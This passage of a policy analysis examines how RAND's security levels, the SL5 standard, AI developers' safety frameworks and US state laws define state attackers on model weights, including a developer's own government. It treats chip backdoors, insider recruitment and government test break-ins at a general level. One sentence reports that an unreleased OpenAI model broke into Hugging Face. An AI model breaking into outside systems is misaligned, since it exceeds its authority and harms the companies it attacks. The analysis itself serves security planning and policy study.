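The shared supplier would matter more if the layers were better, because an attacker would gain more by getting around them. If each layer failed only once in ten attempts, eight independent layers would all fail once in 100 million attempts. If four of them depended on a supplier that the attacker controls half the time, all eight would fail about once in 20,000 attempts.

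A company that applied RAND's definition strictly would count the four related layers as one. It would then have five layers, and the chance that all five fail would be 0.5⁵, or about 3.1 percent, which is close to the answer above. But someone would first have to notice that the four layers are related. RAND says to test each layer separately, which would not show that one supplier could make four layers fail together.

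The most likely shared supplier is the maker of the AI chips. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires one chip to store secret keys, keep its memory hidden from the rest of the computer, encrypt its traffic with other chips, and reject unapproved code. It warns that someone who modifies a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that "bypass[es] all other security mechanisms". The chip's designer would be in a similar position, and when an American developer buys American-designed chips, that designer is under the home government's legal authority.

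The standard already has one rule against shared weaknesses. Traffic between two facilities must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other. The rule follows the NSA's "Rule of Two" principle and protects well against a flaw in one manufacturer's product. However, two American manufacturers would satisfy it, and the US government has power over both. Buying one device from another country would help, as long as the foreign manufacturer, unlike Crypto AG, was independent of the US government.

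### Whether later work changed the attacker

Later proposals mostly still defined attackers by capability, but some gave the home government a much larger role in the defense. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns the highest level into detailed requirements, and RAND's report on algorithmic insights extends all five levels to know-how. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to get American developers to improve their security. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of the 2024 report on weights, proposed a national program to make the top level achievable.

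| Work | Words for the top attacker | Role for government |
|---|---|---|
| *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | "the top-priority operations of the world's most cyber-capable institutions" | Possible help with vetting, encryption devices and chips |
| RAND on algorithmic insights | "an adversary with capability level Y", on the scale from OC1 to OC5 | Possible support at the two highest levels |
| Mitch and colleagues | "nation-state threat actor" | Depends on the option, from adviser to regulator and inspector |
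| Nevo | "adversarial nation states" and "the most capable nation states" | Leader of the program, owner of data centers and tester of defenses |

The nonprofit SL5 Task Force released a preliminary draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. The task force wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The people thanked in the draft include the heads or deputy heads of security at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. The attacker in the standard matches an OC5 operation and need not be foreign. The standard covers tampering and sabotage as well as theft, so it also applies to a state that wants to stop a developer's work.

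Many of the measures would work well against a home service. The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", each inside one building, on a network with no outside connection. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. The buildings follow the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets, but they are approved by the company's own security chief, not a government official. The company also issues its own clearances, and anyone without the highest one, presumably including a visiting official, needs a constant escort.

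Staff vetting is the weak point. A company can ask staff to fill in a private version of the US government's security clearance form, but it can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls this kind of vetting "inherently limited" and leaves open whether it is good enough for SL5. If it is not, developers may need classified contracts, shared government information or a new law. These would help to catch an employee working for China, but would do little to catch one working for the agency that supplied the information, and might help that agency choose which employees to try to recruit.

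From the third of five sensitivity levels up, staff also have to report foreign contacts. An American employee who met a GCHQ officer would have to report the meeting, but on its face the rule would not cover a meeting with a CIA officer. A developer could fix this by asking staff to report contact with any intelligence service.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats some government equipment as optional. "If government cooperation is available", a developer might prefer encryption devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than commercial ones. It might also buy some components through Trusted Foundry, a government program for secure chip supply that is open to private companies only when they work for the government. The US government protects its own secrets with certified devices, which is good evidence that they can resist China, and probably GCHQ too, but not that they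 can resist the NSA, which knows more about them than anyone except the manufacturer.

Algorithmic insights are harder than weights to protect without outside help, because a slow cable would hold back a terabyte of weights but wouldn't stop someone from revealing an insight in conversation. To protect insights, RAND relies mainly on compartmentalization, limiting how many people and systems have access to the whole of an insight. The experts it consulted thought that attacks through people were highly feasible for every category of attacker, even OC1. At the two highest levels, the measures include vetting to government standards and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, and RAND says that some may be impossible without government assistance. A developer would therefore be most likely to need its home government's help in guarding against attacks through people, which would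 also be the easiest way for a home service to get information.

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then outlined four options for AI. In the strictest, Congress would require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, including goals for protection against nation-states. A new institute in the Department of Commerce would approve their security plans and inspect their premises, and could suspend their operations. The government would also run its own test break-ins. The other options are security approval for companies that want to sell to the federal government, certification by an industry body, and voluntary cooperation.

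They rated the strictest option highest for security and voluntary cooperation lowest. The strictest option would also give the home government the most detailed knowledge of each company's defenses. This conflicts with SL4, under which a developer keeps important details of its security system secret. Regulation could still improve security, since a regulator could force companies to fix weaknesses that any state might use. But foreign services would want to steal the regulator's files, and home services might simply ask for them unless the law kept the regulator separate from intelligence work.

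Nevo's proposal relies most on the home state. It mentions "the most capable nation states", which include the United States, but its subtitle is about protecting "American AI". Its supplier review would look for components "sourced from or vulnerable to adversary nations". A backdoor that the NSA had put into an American component would fall outside that description. So would a GCHQ backdoor, although another part of the proposal would put foreign components in general under extra oversight.

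The Defense Department or the Energy Department would lead construction of SL5 data centers at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as they run the national laboratories. Nevo argues that nobody is likely to build such a data center without government support, which is plausible given the cost. The data center would be a big improvement for a developer worried about rivals, but its walls, guards and isolated network would protect the weights from everyone except the government. A sealed device that could not output the weights would be more useful there than in the developer's own building, because it would still protect the weights after the developer had lost physical control.

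The NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would also attack important AI systems four times a year as a test, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins, deception and real insiders' login details. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Nevo argues that commercial testers cannot reproduce states' advanced techniques, and that a developer that never faced them could only guess whether its defenses worked. The exercises would also most directly test whether a developer could keep out its home services. But the agencies would learn each system's layout and its staff's habits, and they could hold back their best methods, so a company that passed would not know whether it could stop a real attempt.

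## Which state attackers do AI developers' own frameworks cover?

Anthropic does not distinguish between friendly and rival states in its safety policy. Until February 2026, the security standard for its most capable models did not cover targeted theft attempts by any state, so it excluded the NSA and GCHQ as well as China's Ministry of State Security. Anthropic now recommends that every developer protect the most powerful future models even from "top-tier states", but it has not promised to do so itself if its competitors do not. Google and OpenAI base their security measures on how dangerous a model is and do not specify which attackers they want to prevent from stealing it.

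All three companies publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous abilities in a model to the safeguards the company will apply. Companies revise these policies often, and Anthropic had published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* by July 2026. The table includes version 3.4 (2026) and version 2.2 (2025), because the older version goes into more detail about states. It also includes Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as OpenAI applied it to its model Astra in 2026.

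| Policy | Words for state attackers | "Foreign", or a country named? | Security promised | Role for government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 14, 2025) | "state-sponsored programs", "state-level adversaries" | No | ASL-3, against most attackers other than determined states | US government hears when a model needs more than basic protection |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 8, 2026) | "top-tier states" | No | For itself, ASL-3 or better; for the industry, roughly RAND's SL4 | Possible regulator |
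| Google, version 3.1 (April 17, 2026) | "threat actors", a general term | Not in its definition of misuse | A recommended level for the most dangerous capabilities, or security that Google judges adequate | Possible adviser |
| OpenAI, as applied to Astra (August and September 2026) | None in the list of added protections | Not in that list | Extra protection and encryption of Astra's weights | Tester of Astra's hacking ability |

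### Google and OpenAI

Google defines misuse as "threat actors" using a released or stolen model to cause harm. This covers a friendly intelligence service if it would use the model harmfully. The definition therefore allows a planner to leave out the home government if they expect it to use a stolen model responsibly.

For the most dangerous capabilities, Google recommends a level of security for a model's weights, but it can go ahead at a different level if it judges the protection adequate. It can base that judgment on the protection matching or exceeding what similar models get, so the standard depends partly on what other developers do. If the NSA could break into every leading developer, Google could match its competitors and still be vulnerable to the NSA. Google can also decide that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks, and then no state would need to steal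 them.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the new effort goes into monitoring OpenAI's own models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent.

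OpenAI was still using the existing framework on September 1. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classifies Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The NSA and CIA have long collected such flaws, so a private copy of Astra would be useful to them as well as to their rivals.

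OpenAI's added protections for Astra included isolated testing environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). These measures protect against theft in general, and the list does not identify particular attackers. OpenAI also planned to ask government agencies to evaluate Astra's hacking ability before release. An agency can test a model without having its weights, but the tests would show the agency how useful a copy would be.

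### The states that ASL-3 left out

Anthropic's older policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that get stricter as models get more dangerous. ASL-2's security safeguards were meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its security safeguards also applied to models that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

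Anthropic clarified which attackers ASL-3 security covered when it introduced version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. Under version 2.2, the standard covered hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state-sponsored programs that used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". For example, an intelligence service might send the same malicious email to thousands of companies and see who opens it. Anthropic would have to withstand that email even if the sender were the Chinese Ministry of State Security or the NSA.

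Anthropic's standard left out state-sponsored programs that "specifically target us", for instance with a newly invented attack or through a compromised insider. It also left out about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop attacks that use unknown software flaws. The second exclusion shows that Anthropic was sorting attackers by what they could do, so the standard still covered states that used ordinary methods.

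Anthropic made both exclusions because it expected further testing to confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". A model that can help an amateur make a weapon may be of little help to a government that employs weapons scientists. If testing showed otherwise, the model would need stronger safeguards than ASL-3.

This reasoning works for the harm it addresses, but it mostly leaves out a state's other motives for wanting the weights. An American agency would gain a great deal by taking them to help with surveillance, as would a Chinese intelligence service by taking them for a Chinese company. Neither would get any closer to a new weapon, and ASL-3 does not account for these other gains.

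Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed it. Its report on the launch, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), listed "nation-state attackers" as out of scope, without the policy's condition about targeting. The report still counted "undifferentiated attacks from state-sponsored groups" as in scope.

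Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, and some of them hinder any attacker, including the states it left out of scope. Employees who need the weights must use a physical security key, explain why they need access, and get a second person's approval, and their access then expires. A CIA officer who had recruited one engineer would therefore still need to fool or recruit a colleague. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. It described these limits as preliminary and expected them to become tight enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, even for someone who had broken into much of the network. Anthropic claimed that its controls would protect it well against most attackers, but it made no such claim about determined states.

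### The change to insiders in May 2025

Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, the same month as the launch. Anthropic (2026) describes it in the policy's version history as a "minor revision" to one footnote. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the revision extended the exclusion to every state-compromised insider and every "sophisticated" insider.

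"Sophisticated" here refers to access, not skill. An insider is sophisticated if they have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, and basic if they have no access. A skilled hacker in the sales department could therefore be a basic insider, while an ordinary engineer who sometimes needs the weights for work is a sophisticated one. Since the revision, the standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders, who are the people best placed to steal the weights, even when no state is involved.

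The next table applies three versions to invented cases. The answers are the same whether the state is the United States, Britain or China.

| Attempt on the weights | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4, as advice to all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state sends a well-known attack to thousands of companies | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A state invents a new attack for use on Anthropic | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
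| A state recruits an employee who has no access to the weights | Unclear | Not covered | Covered |
| An employee with access steals the weights alone | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

The "unclear" case arises because the main text already excluded states that targeted the company through insiders, while the old footnote excluded only the most sophisticated of those insiders. Version 2.2 removed the inconsistency by widening the exclusion. The last column applies only to models far more capable than those that triggered ASL-3, with an exemption for some attackers.

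Anthropic explained that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this did not warrant protection against either group of insiders. The argument is more convincing for states than for lone employees, because an intelligence service that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, whereas an angry employee could publish the weights. But intelligence services have leaks too, as the CIA did with Vault 7, and a copy held by a friendly service could also end up with the amateurs Anthropic was worried about.

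### Leaving out every state is different from trusting some

ASL-3 gave an American developer no assurance against either the US or the Chinese government. The standard excluded the NSA because the agency was too capable and because the model would not help it do the kind of harm that the standard counted, not because it was American. An American company that wrote "we protect our weights against foreign intelligence services" would also exclude the NSA, but only because the agency is domestic.

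The two kinds of exclusion have different effects as security improves. Anthropic expected to need a stricter standard, ASL-4, for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. The standard's security half would protect against theft by "state-level adversaries". That wording brings the NSA and GCHQ back into scope, because both have the abilities of a state. A promise to protect against foreign intelligence services would exclude the NSA at every level, however much the company spent on security.

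In Anthropic's description of ASL-4, "adversaries" most likely means "attackers", not only hostile states, and "state-level" describes how strong they are. In the same table, Anthropic described ASL-3 as protection against "non-state adversaries", a group that includes common criminals and dishonest employees. This reading rests on two short phrases, because Anthropic never published the details of ASL-4 in version 2.2.

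Version 2.2 did distinguish between governments in its rules on cooperation. Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2. It also expected to share test results with the US government if it kept training a model without releasing it to the public. Both arrangements were sensible for public safety, but they also meant that one of the governments able to steal a model would learn early which models were worth stealing. Anthropic made no such promise to the British or Chinese governments. The governance commitments in version 3.0 no longer include the promise to notify the US government.

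### "Top-tier states" in version 3.0 and later

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a complete rewrite, version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its table of safeguards has one column for what Anthropic plans to do itself and another for what it recommends the whole industry do. State attackers appear in the industry recommendations. The passages about them are the same in version 3.4, although Anthropic changed some capability thresholds between the two versions.

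Anthropic's strongest recommendation is for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development, energy and AI itself. It says developers of such models should make a strong argument that theft of the weights would not make any user, "including those backed by top-tier states", significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably take "security roughly in line with RAND SL4". It suggests about the same level for models that could help create new chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic power, but says the right level depends on who the strongest plausible attackers are.

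The United States is a top-tier state by any ordinary measure, and the phrase has no word like "foreign" or "hostile" that would exclude it. Insiders are also included again. Developers should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest access could not do much more to cause a catastrophe, and the controls should restrict everyone up to the chief executive. An engineer secretly working for the CIA would count the same as one working for China.

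Anthropic does exempt attackers who are subject to a credible industry-wide safety regime, saying they "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". The words "each other's" suggest that the exemption is for AI developers, since they are the ones with weights to lose. If Anthropic and a Chinese rival were both bound by such a regime, neither would have to plan for theft by the other. GCHQ, although it belongs to an allied government, has no frontier model and would not obviously be bound by the regime, so it would remain a threat.

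It is less clear from the wording whether the exemption would apply to a government that enforced the regime. Anthropic would like third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are good enough, possibly through national regulation. A US agency with that job would enforce the rules but might not be subject to them. Someone who trusted the agency would probably treat it as exempt.

A developer could also exclude friendly states in two less visible ways. The recommendation calls for security strong enough for "the strongest plausible threat actors", and a developer might consider theft by its own government implausible. The recommendation is about catastrophic harm, which Anthropic illustrates with existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. A developer could accept that the NSA might steal a model and still believe that the NSA would never cause a catastrophe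 with it. Both are judgments about intent that a developer could make without mentioning the government.

Anthropic's own commitments are much weaker than the recommendations. For models that could help create new weapons, it will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which never covered attacks by determined states. For models that can automate research, it will fund ambitious research projects on security against "the world's best-resourced attackers", but it does not guarantee that they will succeed. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched the projects and set more detailed goals for them.

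The recommendations become more binding in some circumstances. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay its work until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained "along the lines of" the recommendations. If all its competitors with models this capable have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and will delay its work until it can. Its obligation to keep out top-tier states therefore depends on how far ahead it is and on what its competitors do.

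In November 2026, Anthropic said it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish account of a Financial Times report. The critics mentioned in the article objected to a race toward AI that can build itself, the kind of capability the "top-tier states" passage concerns. Even if that was the part Anthropic activated, reaching the threshold would not by itself require the company to meet SL4.

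Anthropic has already completed one goal related to state attackers, but it concerned misuse, not theft. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company wanted to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, hoping to stay ahead of "even state-sponsored threat actors" with large teams. It counted the goal as met in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of its public bug bounties. Outperforming hundreds of bounty hunters is a real achievement, but none of them had the resources of the NSA or a Chinese service, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against a state.

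### Can one company be expected to keep states out?

Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations partly because it doubted that it could meet the highest standards alone. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) cited RAND's judgment that the strongest protection against states was not yet possible and would need help from the national security community, and noted that governments had been slow to act on AI safety.

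This argument is only partly relevant to the standard Anthropic recommends, because RAND's judgment was about SL5 and Anthropic recommends roughly SL4. SL4 may still be very hard to reach, and Anthropic was reportedly at or just below SL3 in December 2026. But Anthropic's current level does not show whether it falls short because SL4 is unachievable or because reaching SL4 is expensive and slows down research.

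Needing government help is also awkward for a company whose recommended standard covers attacks by the NSA, since the company might need the NSA's advice to meet that standard.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, identifies a different main argument, which concerns competition and would apply even if SL4 were achievable. If Anthropic paused for a year to build SL4 defenses and its competitors did not, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would have less opportunity to do safety research on leading models. A state that wanted a powerful model could also steal one from a developer with weaker security, so the pause might achieve little.

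That last point is strongest if several companies have equally good models. If one company is clearly ahead, its competitors' weights are a poor substitute, and its own security matters much more. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead fits this reasoning. But it is often unclear who leads, and the company would have to judge its own position. Anthropic admits it will often lack enough information to know whether the conditions apply.

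The competitive argument predates version 3.0. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. By default, though, if Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 security even with temporary measures, it would delete the model's weights, although it expected such steps to be rare. Version 3.0 includes wider recommendations, but Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

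The new policy describes a much more demanding standard than ASL-3. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, approved of the policy's reference to SL4 and its recommendation to guard against insiders up to the chief executive. But determined states are still not among the attackers Anthropic has promised to stop in all circumstances.

The SL5 Task Force is more optimistic and is targeting 2028 or 2029 for SL5. Its draft standard suggests that "not yet possible" in 2024 reflected a lack of technology and investment, which could change within a few years. But nobody has yet shown that a working frontier developer can meet the standard, so it does not refute Anthropic's argument.

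### What comes with a RAND level

A developer that refers to SL4 doesn't need to write its own description of the attacker, because RAND's definition of the level includes one. That description is based on the attacker's resources, so by choosing SL4, Anthropic includes its own country's intelligence services even though it never mentions them.

RAND's caveat about home soil also applies to frameworks that cite its security levels. A US developer that reached SL4 could claim more confidence in its defenses against GCHQ than against the NSA. The phrase "roughly in line with RAND SL4" doesn't reflect that difference, so a reader would have to consult RAND's report to find it.

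Some of the specific measures also focus on foreign states. For example, those on test attackers and investors refer to foreign services and foreign ownership. If a developer copied these measures exactly, its description of the attacker would include its own government, but some of its checks would not. The word "roughly" lets the developer correct this, but it also lets the developer skip measures that are costly or inconvenient.

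SL4 also doesn't match the phrase "top-tier states". RAND designed SL4 to defend against such states' standard operations, and SL5 to defend against their few top-priority ones. A model that could automate the work of the best AI researchers would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation.

So a developer could reach SL4 and still be unable to make the argument about states that Anthropic recommends. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying that security should match the strongest plausible attacker, which might mean going beyond SL4. How far beyond SL4 an American developer decides to go depends on whether it thinks the US government, as well as the Chinese government, might make its model a top-priority target.

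## How do governments describe state attackers to AI developers?

Governments define state attackers in different ways, and one US department uses two definitions. The Commerce Department keeps a list of "foreign adversaries", which includes China and Russia and could never include the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the same department, counts any state that tries to exploit an organization's computer systems as an attacker. California and New York make large developers explain how they protect their model weights from "unauthorized" transfer, which covers theft by any state but probably not transfer under a lawful order. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers must plan for insiders and small hacking groups but can largely decide which states to expect attacks from.

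These texts also differ in legal force. The Commerce Department's list is a federal regulation, which eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries* shows as it stood on August 7, 2026. NIST's guide to assessing risk, which ICANN's *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology* outlines, is only advice for private companies. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and its current wording comes from the bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*.

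| Text | Issuer | Words for the attacker | Type of definition | Does it include the NSA, for an American developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of foreign adversaries | US Commerce Department | Five countries and one politician | Identity | No |
| Risk assessment guide | NIST | "states that seek to exploit" | Intent | Yes, if it attacks |
| SB 53 | California legislature | "internal or external parties" | Neither capability nor identity | Yes for theft, probably not for a lawful order |
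| RAISE Act | New York legislature | "internal or external parties" | Neither capability nor identity | Yes for theft, probably not for a lawful order |
| Code of practice | Published by the European Commission | "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors" | Capability for small groups, the developer's judgment for states | Only if the developer expects it to attack, or if it uses an insider |

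### Two definitions in one department

The Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries consists of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the "Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro". The secretary of commerce puts a foreign government or person on the list for "a long-term pattern or serious instances of conduct significantly adverse" to American security. Because the test is based on conduct, an ally that stole an American company's weights could in principle meet it, but the ally would not legally be an adversary until the secretary named it. The US government cannot qualify, because the rule applies only to foreign governments and persons.

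According to eCFR, the secretary's list applies "solely" to one executive order and the rules made under it, which cover transactions in information and communications technology. The department did not write it as a guide to who might steal AI models, but a developer that promises to keep out "foreign adversaries" has to define the phrase, and a federal list with that name is an obvious place to look.

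The list would make a poor threat model. It includes Cuba but not Britain, although Britain's GCHQ could almost certainly mount a stronger operation than any Cuban service. The secretary can also revise the list with immediate effect and without asking for public comment. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the entry for China mentioned Hong Kong but not Macau, which a later amendment added. A developer that based its defenses on the list could have to add or drop an attacker whose capabilities had not changed.

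The Justice Department has a similar list of "countries of concern" for its rules on Americans' personal data. eCFR's *Determination of countries of concern* names the same first five countries, but its sixth entry is Venezuela itself, not Maduro. A Venezuelan intelligence service under a different president would therefore be on the Justice Department's list, but might not be on the Commerce Department's. The attorney general also had to find that each country posed a significant risk of exploiting American data. This test is closer to a developer's concerns because it covers what a country might do with something it obtained. But the rule still relies on a list of named countries, which includes no American allies.

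The secretary of commerce relies partly on reports from the US intelligence community, which includes the NSA and the CIA, to decide which governments count as adversaries. This makes sense, since those agencies know more about foreign services than the rest of the government does. But a developer that bases its threat model on the secretary's list of adversaries is relying on the judgment of agencies that could attack it themselves and that the list cannot include.

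The list is also of little use to developers elsewhere. It includes China, where DeepSeek is based, but leaves out the intelligence services of France, where Mistral is based, and of France's allies.

NIST's guide names no countries in its table of possible attackers, so an American, French or Chinese developer could use the table unchanged. According to ICANN's outline, the table covers individuals, groups, organizations or states "that seek to exploit the organization's dependence on cyber resources". It lists "nation-state" as one type of attacker, alongside others such as "trusted insider".

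A state belongs in NIST's table because of what it is trying to do. China's Ministry of State Security does not count for a company it has no interest in, and the NSA counts if it tries to break into a developer's systems. A planner who does not expect the NSA to attack will therefore leave it out. The guide also presents the table as a sample and allows an assessment to cover a single source of threats, so a developer could follow NIST's method carefully and still study only China.

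### What "unauthorized" covers

California's SB 53 applies its main rules to "large frontier developers". These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

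"External parties" includes every intelligence service in the world, and "internal parties" includes an employee who works for one. This wording is much broader than "foreign adversaries", and broader than a definition by capability, because it also covers amateurs. The law limits this scope with the word "unauthorized", which it does not define. The word could mean without the company's permission, as it normally does in computer security, or without permission under the law. The table applies both meanings to invented cases involving an American developer.

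| What happens to the weights | Did the company permit it? | Did American law permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| China's Ministry of State Security hacks in and copies them | No | No |
| GCHQ hacks in and copies them, with a British warrant | No | No |
| The NSA hacks in and copies them, with no legal authority | No | No |
| The FBI secretly copies them, with an American court's warrant | No | Yes |
| An American court orders the company to hand them over, and it obeys | Yes, under orders | Yes |
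| A British court orders the company's London office to hand them over, and it obeys | Yes, under orders | Unclear |
| The company agrees to put a copy in a national laboratory | Yes | Yes |

All three thefts in the first rows are unauthorized under either meaning. The British warrant makes no difference, since permission from a British official would hardly count under a California law. The clause has no exception for American agencies, so a developer that left the NSA out of its plans because the agency was American would be misreading it.

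The two meanings conflict in the case of the secret FBI copy, which a security engineer would call unauthorized and a government lawyer probably would not. This disagreement may not matter much in practice, because defenses that keep out other hackers would also slow down the FBI's hackers.

When a court orders a company to hand over its weights, or the company agrees to transfer them, its own staff copy the weights and the security system records the copy as approved. A developer could therefore meet California's requirement on weights and still have no protection against a lawful order from its own government. The legislature may have intended this, since it would be strange for a state law to make companies resist valid federal orders.

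California's law also makes an exception for the home government elsewhere. The framework deals with "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the US military lawfully used a model in a cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage abroad, the developer would not have to treat that as a catastrophic risk.

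The exception covers only lawful activity by the federal government. It would not excuse an illegal theft by the CIA or the resulting damage, and a risk from GCHQ using a stolen model would stay within the definition even if GCHQ acted lawfully in Britain. The exception also appears in the definition of catastrophic risk, not in the separate clause on securing weights, so the wording gives a developer no clear permission to lower its defenses for an American agency. Someone could still argue that the exception limits that clause too, because the law defines the whole framework as a way to deal with catastrophic risks.

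A developer cannot know in advance whether a secret federal operation would be lawful. It would have to decide whether an unlawful one was "foreseeable", and most American companies would probably decide that it was not. They might then leave everything the federal government does out of their plans, which would make the exception broader in practice than its wording suggests.

### How a published promise becomes binding

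SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with its own framework, but it does not set a minimum level of security. California can impose civil penalties for violations, so the developer's own description of its attackers has legal weight. If a company writes that it protects its weights against all intelligence services and then skips the defenses it described, it has broken the law, whether the service it failed to plan for is Chinese or American.

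A company can reduce this risk by promising less. It could leave states out, promise protection only against "foreign adversaries", or write something vague about "sophisticated threats". A law meant to make developers more open therefore gives their lawyers a reason to be less specific about states. This incentive is limited, because a successful theft does not prove that a company failed to follow its framework. The separate ban on misleading statements also exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

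California could probably hold Anthropic to the safeguards it promises to adopt, but not to the standard for defending against "top-tier states" that it recommends to the whole industry.

A theft of weights does not always have to appear in the public record either. Under SB 53, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Unauthorized access to weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". An intelligence service that copied a model and used it to translate intercepted messages would not directly injure anyone, so the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule unless it met another part of the definition. The rule is the same for Chinese, British and American thefts, and it makes an absence of reports even weaker evidence that no state has stolen a model.

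If a theft did have to be reported, the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general could pass the report to the federal government, after strongly considering any risk to national security. If a federal agency had committed the theft, the report might reach the government that ordered the theft.

### The phrase New York removed

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, described attackers by their capability. It required developers to describe how they would reduce the risk of unauthorized access or misuse "including by sophisticated actors". This phrase refers to skill, so it covers the NSA, GCHQ and the Chinese ministry. The wording was still in the version that went to the governor in 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*.

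The 2026 bill replaced that version with a text modeled on California's SB 53. Its clause on weights uses the same wording as SB 53 and doesn't mention sophisticated actors. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the purpose as closer alignment with California, so the legislature probably dropped the phrase to make the laws match, not because it had decided that states were less of a threat. "External parties" still includes sophisticated attackers, but a company might now concentrate on ordinary criminals, whereas under the earlier wording developers had to plan for sophisticated attackers in particular.

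The change also affected which thefts a developer has to report. The original bill counted theft of a model's weights as a "safety incident" if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. The developer had 72 hours to report it to the state's attorney general. A theft by a hostile service would often have met this test. A theft by a friendly one might not have, because the developer could argue that the agency would use the model responsibly. The current text keeps the 72-hour limit but, like California's, counts unauthorized access to weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury. It therefore treats friendly and hostile thieves alike, mostly because developers no longer have to report thefts by either that cause no physical harm.

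The two versions also treat the federal government differently. The original bill exempted a developer from the main requirements where they would "strictly conflict" with its contract with a federal agency. If an agency's contract required a copy of a model under the agency's own security rules, the contract could have overridden the state's rules. The requirements would still have applied to the developer's other uses of the model. The current version instead has California's exclusion for lawful federal activity, which does not depend on a contract.

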